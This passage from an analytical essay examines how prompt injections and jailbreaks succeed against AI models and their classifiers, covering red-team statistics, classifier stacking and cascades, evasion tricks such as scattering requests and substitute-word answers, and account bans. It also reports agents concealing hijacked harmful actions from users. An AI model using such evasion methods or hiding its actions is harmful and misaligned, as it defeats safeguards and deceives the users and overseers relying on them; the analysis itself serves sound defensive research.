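Opus 5's measured vulnerability also more than doubled between July and September, although the model was the same. The September set included newer attacks and scenarios, and the test setup had changed. These percentages are therefore useful for comparing models within one test, but they don't give the chance that an attack on a real user will work. The comparison between companies also needs some caution, because Anthropic chose to publish it and Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, with whatever extra safeguards those had.

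### Where the formula goes wrong

With 200 attempts, the difference is much larger. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have had a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach that rate. The chance of 200 independent attempts all failing is about 1 in 10^17, but in the test the attacker failed on all 200 about 21% of the time.

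The 78.6% is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once in 200 attempts. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. If the February test did too, the attacker broke 11 of the 14 without safeguards and 8 with them. The three that withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards must have had a success rate per attempt far below 17.8%.

The Opus 5 card allows a more direct check because it reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The attacker made 200 attempts per scenario in the computer-use and coding tests, and 10 in the browser test. The third column shows how many scenarios would have had at least one success if every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding. All figures are for models that reasoned before answering and had no added safeguards.

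| Test and model | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken, predicted | Scenarios broken, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 14 of 14 | 7 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 126 of 129 | 81 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 |

In the second row, which is the clearest case, the attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5, an average of 0.54%. That average doesn't reflect the success rate in any one scenario, because all 15 successes came from the same scenario, where 7.5% of attempts worked. None of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios succeeded.

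For a given average success rate per try, repeated tries always break fewer scenarios when the rate varies between scenarios than when it is the same in all of them. In the extreme case, the attack always succeeds in some scenarios and never in the rest, so further tries gain the attacker nothing.

Because success rates differ between scenarios, each failure also makes it more likely that the attacker is facing a scenario where attempts don't work. The formula leaves this out and gives the 31st attempt the same chance of working as the first. Suppose, as in the test of Opus 5, that one scenario in 14 is weak, that attempts there work 7.5% of the time, and that attempts on the rest never work. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of scenario this is starts with a 7.1% chance of facing the weak one. After 30 failures that chance is down to 0.7%, and the next attempt is about a tenth as likely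 to work as the first.

An attacker who needs one company's documents has to accept whatever scenario that company presents. An attacker who will take anyone's documents can move on after a few failures until they find a weak scenario. The defender's dilemma better describes the second attacker's position.

### When attempts repeat each other

A scenario that survives 200 attempts may still be vulnerable, because the attacker may have tried the same few ideas over and over. Suppose an attacker knows five techniques, each with a 10% chance of suiting a given scenario, and a technique works every time if it suits the scenario and never otherwise. After 200 attempts, 40 with each technique, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 41% (1 − 0.9^5), the same as after trying each technique once.

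Automated attackers do seem to get stuck in this way. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an experiment by researchers from universities in Canada, China and Sweden. They ran two attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each tool's attacks and then tested it against three attacks it had not been trained on.

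The model trained on the larger collection was less well protected. At worst, the attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on the smaller collection. The difference of eight tasks is small, and the researchers had picked those tasks because they were known weak spots, but they saw the same pattern in three of the four setups they tried.

They attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to enforce variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool had satisfied its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore rely on only a handful of ideas.

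The same researchers built a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques, and used the results to retrain agents. Attackers then rewrote their text over about 250 tries and exploited at most four of the 40 weak spots. Zorz adds that one retrained agent finished slightly more ordinary tasks than before, so its resistance didn't come from refusing to work. The models were small, and larger ones may respond differently to this training.

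### Skill and persistence

The September card helps to separate scenarios that are truly hard from attackers who repeat themselves. It covers two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, in the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained both versions on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, but it trained the newer one for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 they did as follows:

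| Attacker | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Older Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Newer Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Newer Shade, with probes on | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The newer attacker broke all 13 scenarios that the older one failed to break. Its extra training helped more than 199 extra attempts did, since a single attempt by the newer attacker had a 91% chance of working on average, while 200 attempts by the older one broke only 68% of the scenarios.

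That training was a long series of attempts, made earlier and on other models, that the count of 200 does not include. Schell warned about this kind of rehearsal in 1979. Practice on older Claude models carried over very well to a newer one, although earlier results suggested that practice on a weak model may not help much against a strong one. Anthropic stresses that the newer attacker had an unrealistic advantage because it had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker would not usually have a copy of the victim's setup, though many people use the same popular products in similar ways.

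The last row of the table covers probes, safeguards that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Probes cut the success rate per attempt from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded in every scenario within 200 attempts. At 18%, an attacker needs five or six attempts on average, compared with about one without probes. Probes are therefore valuable to an operator who can limit the attacker to one or two tries, but in this test they gave almost no protection against an attacker with 200.

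The same tests revealed a weakness that results for a single model would not show. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, it sends the request to the older Opus 4.8, which is less capable of causing harm. About 64% of requests in the test with the newer attacker were sent to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through that older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. The classifier may have sent the strongest attacks to Opus 4.8, so the two models may not have faced equally strong attacks. Still, a safeguard against dangerous users seems to have given outsiders an easier model to attack.

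Defences did best in the browser test. Anthropic combined probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and none of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 across 110 scenarios worked. Without these safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, in 10 scenarios. However, the test did not use Gray Swan's newer attacker, and its attacks came from earlier work against another model, Opus 4.7. Even with no successes in 110 scenarios, the true share of scenarios where an attack would succeed could still be as high as about 2.7%, at 95% confidence.

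### A contest with 464 attackers

People may be more inventive than an automated tool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for the contest that NIST described. The contest's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer.

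For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Contestants neither ran out of working attacks nor became steadily better at finding them. This is consistent with persistence helping attackers, but it doesn't show that persistence helps in any one scenario, because contestants could switch scenarios and models freely.

Contestants again broke fewer scenarios than the formula predicts when they attacked Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. They made about 12,000 attempts on it, and 0.5% succeeded. If they had spread their attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios in the final results and each attempt had had the same chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some of the gap is because they spread their attempts unevenly.

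The contest also shows that finding one working text can greatly raise an attacker's chances. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Against Opus 4.5, the chance of success per attempt (p in the formula) therefore rose from about one in 200 before the attacker found a working text to about one in two afterwards.

Some attacks also worked far outside the setting where they were discovered. One contestant's template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Success rates against several models rose sharply after people found effective methods and began to reuse them. Reuse makes an attacker more productive, but it also gives the defender a single pattern to block, as the attackers' reused server did for Lockheed Martin.

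Success rates varied widely between models, and so did the agents' tendency to hide what had happened. The last column gives the share of harmful actions that the agent's final answer also concealed:

| Model | Attempts that worked | Harmful actions concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% |

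About three-quarters of Opus 4.5's harmful actions left some clue in its answer or otherwise failed the test of concealment. The intruder's dilemma relies on such opportunities for detection, though a user would read the clue only after the action. The true shares of concealed actions may be lower than the table suggests, because contestants saw the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they had little reason to submit one that the answer plainly revealed.

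All 13 models are now old, and most ran without the step-by-step reasoning that newer ones often use. The contest's data on how successes accumulated has more lasting value than its ranking.

### Attack papers and defence papers

Researchers need only one working attack to show that a defence fails, but to show that it holds, they have to persuade readers about all attacks, including those nobody has thought of yet, which no experiment can cover. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

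Readers are right to be suspicious of a claimed 0% attack success rate, because it covers only the attacks the defender tried, and a defender who tries weak attacks will get an impressive result. Such a figure may offer little assurance. Opus 4.6 had a 0% rate in coding, but by July an automated attacker had broken the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios.

But the asymmetry comes as much from how attacks are studied as from the systems themselves. In a laboratory, all four assumptions behind the defender's dilemma hold almost by design. The researcher's goal is a successful attack, failures use up only computing time, the researcher chooses how many attempts to make, and nobody responds to the attack. A working example proves that a defence can fail, but an operator also needs to know how often it fails, how much harm each failure does to the operator, and what the attacker spends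 or risks on each attempt. One example can't show any of these.

Repetition can also be hard to tell apart from a change of method. VentureBeat cites a test by the company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 rose from a 4.3% baseline to 78.5% in conversations of several turns. Building up to a request over several messages is a different attack from repeating the first one, so comparing the two percentages doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The rise may still be a sign that defences wear down under sustained attack, as VentureBeat interprets it.

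### What the tests leave out

The defences in these tests stay the same from the first attempt to the 200th. No operator bans the account, blocks the sender, studies the failed attempts or patches the weakness that an early success exposed. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't normally know the target's setup, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Contest participants could see the user's conversation with the agent and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so the published rates are higher than an outsider should expect.

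Other features could make the rates too low. Each contest attack had one chance to influence the agent, through text in one place, whereas a real attacker might plant text in several places or build up an attack over weeks. Collections of old attacks are weak evidence of how well methods invented later will work, as the jump between the two versions of Shade shows. An attack with a low success rate can still have many victims when thousands of agents read the same text.

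The number of victims depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 1,000 users of the same assistant, and the average success rate is 0.1%. If each mailbox were an independent attempt, the attacker would have a 63% chance of getting at least one victim and would rarely get more than three. Suppose instead that one email in 500 works on this assistant, and that a working email succeeds against half of the users who receive it. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but the attacker gets no victims 499 times in 500 and about 500 victims the other time.

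The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but the second case is probably closer to the truth, since a text that works once often works again on the same model. In that case, an attacker benefits from testing emails in advance on a private copy of the assistant and sending only the one that works. Repeating that email also creates the kind of pattern that batch-level monitoring relies on.

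## Do stacked classifiers multiply the attacker's difficulty?

The browser test of Fable 5.1 combined two safeguards, and no attack got past both. Operators of chat assistants also stack safeguards, mostly classifiers, hoping that each extra one multiplies the attacker's work rather than just adding to it. The effect depends on whether the classifiers miss the same attacks and on how much an attacker can learn from a blocked attempt.

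### Separate and shared weaknesses

Three classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks work like the three barriers in the Cloud Security Alliance's example. If any one can block a request and their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three.

Now suppose that 1% of attacks defeat all three at once, perhaps because the classifiers learned from the same examples and these attacks resemble none of them. If the misses are still independent for the other 99%, the combined miss rate is:

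0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1³ ≈ 1.1%

That is eleven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness. Adding a fourth classifier with the same weakness would lower the rate only to 1.01%, while halving the shared weakness would lower it to 0.6% without a fourth classifier. An operator therefore gains more from a classifier that fails in different ways than from another of the same kind.

Extra classifiers also add false alarms. If three classifiers each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, together they can flag up to 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single classifier.

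*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of defence for government chatbots and calculates that combining layers can make successful attacks 10 to 100 times rarer than a single layer would, even if some of the layers' failures are correlated. In its simulation, however, four of the layers together detected 72.9% of attacks and let 27.1% through, which is less than a fourfold reduction even compared with having no layers. The four layers also misclassified 13.8% of harmless requests as attacks, though flagging doubtful cases instead of blocking them cut the effective rate to 2.9%.

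### What a blocked attempt reveals

The miss rates above describe attacks prepared in advance, but an attacker can also search for a way past each layer. Suppose there are three layers, and finding a way past each one takes 1,000 tries on average.

Suppose each of three layers takes about 1,000 tries to bypass. If the attacker can see which layer blocked each try, they can bypass the layers one at a time, and the tries add up to about 3,000, provided the separate bypasses still work when combined. If the attacker sees only that the whole attempt failed, a single try has to get past all three layers at once, and the tries multiply to 1,000³, or a billion. At 100,000 tries a day, 3,000 tries take about 45 minutes and a billion take 27 years.

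Most systems probably fall in between. The model's own refusal may read differently from a classifier's standard message, and an answer that breaks off halfway shows that the request got past the first check. An operator can hide some of this information by giving the same reply whichever layer blocked the request, but then honest users can't tell what was wrong with their requests either.

Feedback made a large difference in an experiment by Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They used TAP, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another judges that the target has given a harmful answer. The target was a small model, Mistral-7B, with OpenAI's moderation filter around it:

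| Attacker | Requests that succeeded | Average rounds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the filter | 28.4% | 2.0 |
| Keeps going until the answer also passes the filter | 88.3% | 3.4 |

Without a filter, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. Against an attacker who took the filter into account, the filter therefore prevented about one success in ten and made the attack take two-thirds more rounds. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder, but an increase from two rounds to three or four is closer to adding to the attacker's difficulty than to multiplying it. The 28.4% success rate is also lower than an operator should expect in practice, because a real attacker would normally notice that no answer had arrived. The researchers call this test preliminary, and it covers only one filter and one small model.

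Attacks that respond to feedback also did best against much stronger models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated tries.

### One classifier on each side of the model

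The best-documented stack of classifiers protects Anthropic's models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first generation. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that defines which content to allow (high-school chemistry, for example) and which to block (buying restricted chemicals). A language model uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the classifiers learn from them.

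An input classifier reads the user's prompt. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the answer stops. The researchers expected each classifier to miss some attacks but hoped the other classifier, or the model's own training, would catch them.

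Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Such a method matters more than a single bad answer because a person without expert training would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best attempt got six answers with about the same detail as an unprotected model's.

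A bug in the software around the classifier caused one report that initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but the bug let up to 128 more tokens reach the user.

The prototype also refused far more requests than a commercial product could. The researchers then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a set of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so they are not evidence that the practical version would resist similar attacks.

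### Reading the answer together with the question

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers had found ways around this design. They got past the input classifier by scattering a forbidden request through harmless material, so that no single part looked dangerous. They got past the output classifier by making the model answer in substitute words that seemed innocent without the prompt. Some attacks combined the two methods. Each classifier checked only half of the conversation, so attackers could work on them separately, and the effort added up instead of multiplying.

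The researchers replaced both with a single "exchange" classifier, which checks the prompt first and then reads the answer alongside it. An odd list of kitchen ingredients may look harmless until it is read with a prompt that gave each ingredient a second meaning. A request scattered in pieces also becomes easier to spot once the model starts putting them together.

In tests with paid attackers, the rate of serious jailbreaks fell by about half when a single exchange classifier replaced two outside classifiers. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Four attacks on the two-classifier design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

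### A cheap check before a costly one

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. To save money, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total. The smaller classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In this arrangement, called a cascade, the second classifier uses more compute and checks only the requests that the first one flags. The attacker therefore needs to fool only one of the two, whereas in a stack where any classifier can block a request, the attacker must fool both. If each independently misses 10% of attacks, a stack misses 1%, but a cascade misses 19% (1 − 0.9²). If the operator makes the first classifier sensitive enough to miss only 1%, the cascade misses 10.9%, slightly more than the second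 classifier would miss alone. A cascade saves compute and reduces false refusals, but it doesn't make attacks harder than using the second classifier alone would.

The final version uses a linear probe for the cheap check. Instead of reading the text with a separate model, a probe uses the numbers that the protected model computes internally while it writes. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds them up and turns the total into a probability:

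p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x stands for the model's internal numbers, w and b are learned from examples, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. During training, the researchers average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe. The model has already computed x, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier.

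When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining a probe with a classifier works well because they make different mistakes. The researchers compared how detectors ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. Two separate classifiers tended to agree with each other, while the probe agreed less with either of them. Averaging the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers, even though all of them had learned from similar data. A likely reason is that an attacker can disguise a request from a separate classifier, but the probe reads the internal activations of the protected model, which has to understand the request to answer it.

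These are the results for the four designs. The last column sets the cost of the older pair of classifiers at 100:

| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
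| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly needs less compute than the exchange classifier, about a fortieth as much. It would have refused about 500 requests in a million. Some of those may have been harmful, so its false positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

There is weaker evidence that the final system is harder to break. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, which did not get answers to all eight questions. But the difference between one success in 198,000 attempts and 13 in 695,000 on the other system could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally easy to break and attempts were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

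Paid attackers can miss jailbreaks. None of them found one that got answers to all eight questions from the system protected by the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Attacks that get through with less to show for it

Getting past a classifier can make the model less capable, as well as taking more tries. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that break up a request and disguise the answer. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the second attack left the model with little ability for an attacker to use. The first left much more of its ability intact, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce it even less.

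When evading a classifier weakens an attack, the layers depend on each other in a way that helps the defender. The LLMail-Inject contest showed a similar pattern for agents, with the assistant less likely to obey planted emails that escaped detection.

Xin and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in ordinary jailbreaks. Their study, which first appeared in December 2025, tested ten published attacks on seven models, with six filters checking the prompt and, in most cases, the answer. Xin and colleagues argue that earlier research exaggerated the threat by mostly testing such attacks on models without filters. On Mistral-7B, for example, the attack TAP succeeded 98% of the time without a filter, but the filter LlamaGuard let only 8% of its attempts through.

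They conclude that some more advanced attacks evade filters but work less often on the model. Their results for Mistral-7B loosely fit this conclusion. Five attacks worked more than 80% of the time without a filter, and OpenAI's filter let through an average of 22% of their attempts. Four others worked between 42% and 67% of the time, and the filter let through 40%. Part of this difference is automatic, though, because a failed attack produces a harmless answer, which a filter on answers should let through.

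Nearly every attack was caught by at least one filter, but this finding needs a check against false alarms. The researchers also gave the filters plain requests without any jailbreak. Half were harmful, and the other half were harmless requests on the same topics, such as one for a history of bomb technology:

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 77% | 5% |
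| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, a general reasoning model | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard stopped nearly all jailbreaks in the study, but it also flagged every harmless request, so the result doesn't show that it can recognize jailbreaks. The results for o3 are better evidence. It let through at most 9% of attempts for any combination of attack and model, with a 14% false positive rate. That rate would be lower on everyday traffic, where few harmless requests mention bombs, but 14% is hundreds of times the refusal rate of Anthropic's system, which covers a much narrower set of topics.

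A count of jailbreaks gives a garbled answer the same weight as a useful one. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for grading jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. The grade depends on how much the answers add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A method that helps only with a flaw every scanner can already detect scores 0, however well it gets past the safeguards.

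Such judgements are open to dispute, particularly when a company grades attacks on its own product. Kovacs reports that a researcher claimed to have got dangerous answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The first point is plausible because Fable 5, like Fable 5.1, passes flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so a user could get an answer to a forbidden-sounding request without beating the classifier.

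### From ten minutes to seven hours

Companies choose how to test their own safeguards, so outside measurements are especially useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The finished attacks were similarly effective, getting the models to comply with 98% and 89% of harmful requests.

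The experts broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but they had to invent their own for the later one. The 40-fold rise in time therefore reflects the lack of a working public attack as well as any increase in the difficulty of finding a new one. Having no public attack to copy matters a great deal against amateurs, who may not be able to devise their own. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

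Seven hours is less than a day's work for a skilled attacker, and by December 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbreaks elicited forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so evading classifiers doesn't have to make the answers much less accurate.

The times also varied between companies and subjects. For biological misuse, one company's recent model took 30 minutes to break and another's took five hours. On a single model, a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. An attacker who wants something outside the best-protected subjects may face almost none of the stacked classifiers.

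One reason is that harmful requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones in some subjects than in others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a biological weapon more dangerous, but security staff ask many of the same questions as hackers. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's hacking classifiers to block some legitimate work as a safety margin. It kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 because that model is better at hacking. Anthropic reported that the newer classifiers made fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category.

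The other reason is targeted investment, including in separate classifiers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), which describes the work of the institute's team, credits the gains to this investment rather than to smarter models. In data from a public contest in attacking agents, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A smarter model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker classifier cannot read. This weakness grows as the model improves, unless the operator improves the classifier too.

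Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and expects attackers to become more sophisticated as defences improve. Later results fit that expectation. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. It worked on every malicious request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

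Breaking the safeguards against hacking took six hours, far longer than the 10 minutes for a less protected subject in 2025, which suggests that strong safeguards have spread beyond biology. But six hours is slightly less than the time for the best biological safeguards that year, so it isn't evidence of another 40-fold rise. Times for different subjects and models are hard to compare, however.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for the jailbreaks, hours of expert work are no longer a good measure of the attacker's difficulty. Computing time and the number of attempts matter more, and the operator can record every attempt that a classifier blocks.

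## What do failed attempts cost the attacker?

A blocked request leaves a record, which the operator can use to close the account that sent the request. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n doesn't include the possibility of losing the account, and neither did the tests that allowed 200 attempts.

### One account

Suppose that each attempt on a chat assistant has one of three results. It succeeds with probability p, it leads the operator to ban the account with probability q, or it fails without consequences and the attacker tries again. Let V be the chance that the account ever succeeds. A failure without consequences puts the attacker back at the start, so:

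V = p + (1 − p − q)V

Solving for V gives:

V = p / (p + q)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (p) and each failure has a 5% chance of leading to a ban (q), the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned (V) is about 2%, even if they never give up. Without bans, the same attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that adaptive attacks need not fit the formula for repeated attempts. They need not fit the formula with bans either. An attacker who learns from failures has a rising p, and one who words requests carefully may have a lower q. The chance of success before a ban depends on the ratio of p to q. Someone who already has a jailbreak that works half the time has a 0.5/0.55, or 91%, chance of succeeding before a ban. Bans therefore work best against people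 who are still searching for a method and do little to stop those who have bought or copied one.

Operators can't simply raise q, because honest users trigger alarms too. A user who sends 10,000 requests a year, each with a 0.001% chance of a mistaken ban, has about a 10% chance of losing the account that year. Banning only after several flags protects these users but also helps attackers. If each attempt has a 5% chance of raising a flag, waiting for the third flag raises the attacker's chance of success from 2% to 5.8%.

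### More accounts

An attacker can open another account after a ban. Each account fails with probability q/(p + q), so the chance that at least one of A accounts succeeds is:

1 − (q / (p + q))^A

For p = 0.1% and q = 5%, this gives:

| Accounts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 50% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 200 | 98% |

With enough accounts, the attacker is almost certain to succeed, which is consistent with the defender's dilemma. On average, a success takes 1/p = 1,000 attempts and (p + q)/p = 51 accounts. The attacker would need the 1,000 attempts even without bans, so the bans add only the cost of the accounts. If an attempt costs one cent and an account costs $1, a success costs $61 on average. If each account needs a new identity that costs $200, the average rises to about $10,200.

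Better classifiers and faster bans also reinforce each other. Halving p or doubling q raises the average number of accounts from 51 to 101, and doing both raises it to 201.

### Hundreds of thousands of queries

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that beat two deployed classifier systems. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack needed roughly 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The accounts used were exempt from bans, which could otherwise have made a large difference to the attack.

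The queries for the two attacks cost only about $330 and $210. If the companies had banned an account for every 1,000 queries, the attacks would have used up about 660 and 800 accounts. Even at $1 each, the accounts would have cost more than the queries.

The attack also required skill. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The difficulty keeps out most amateurs for now, but it would matter much less if somebody released working software.

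UK AISI argues that better classifiers may not be enough, because the attack is a general search method and not a single trick that a developer can patch. A defence that judges each interaction alone also treats the last of 660,000 queries like the first. The institute therefore recommends batch-level monitoring. A simple example is banning an account after repeated flags. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built defences against this attack, but the institute's announcement doesn't include results for them.

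### Bans in practice

Anthropic often bans accounts. It reported banning 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026 update). In that last period, users filed 398,000 appeals and the company reversed 42,000 bans.

These totals can't be used to estimate q. They cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and they don't show how many attempts an attacker makes before a ban. The eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or a campaign against one kind of account. The reversals, about one in nine appeals, give only a lower limit on mistaken bans, since some honest users won't have appealed.

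Some attackers can replace banned accounts on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one the company bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Its customers were collecting Claude's answers to copy its abilities, not to jailbreak it (The Hacker News, February 2026). But if someone used 20,000 accounts for jailbreaking, with p = 0.1% and q = 5%, about 390 would succeed before being banned.

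The price of a new identity therefore matters a great deal. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. The company said it does this in a small number of cases, when activity suggests fraud or abuse. Limiting the check to suspicious accounts spares most honest users, but an attacker can use each new account until the request arrives and then abandon it, in which case the check works like an ordinary ban. A check at sign-up would make every account more expensive for an attacker, but it would also put off honest users who don't want to hand over a passport.

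Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest measuring bans by the time an attacker loses to them. Their hypothetical developer checks identities and bans repeat offenders. Its testers keep their accounts during the main test, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer tells them when it would have banned them. For each ban, it adds to their hours of work the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. A jailbreak that takes seven hours of work and 50 bans, at two hours each, would count as 107 hours.

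The developer then estimates how many people would give up before spending that long. In an example simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards, and the risk passes the developer's limit three months later. That leaves time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the model's numbers highly uncertain and say the approach is hard to justify where a few requests or a few days are enough to cause serious harm.

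### Requests that look harmless one at a time

An operator can ban an account only if something about its requests looks wrong. Attackers may avoid a ban by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) recount a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers with thirty targets around the world gave Claude small tasks that resembled defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

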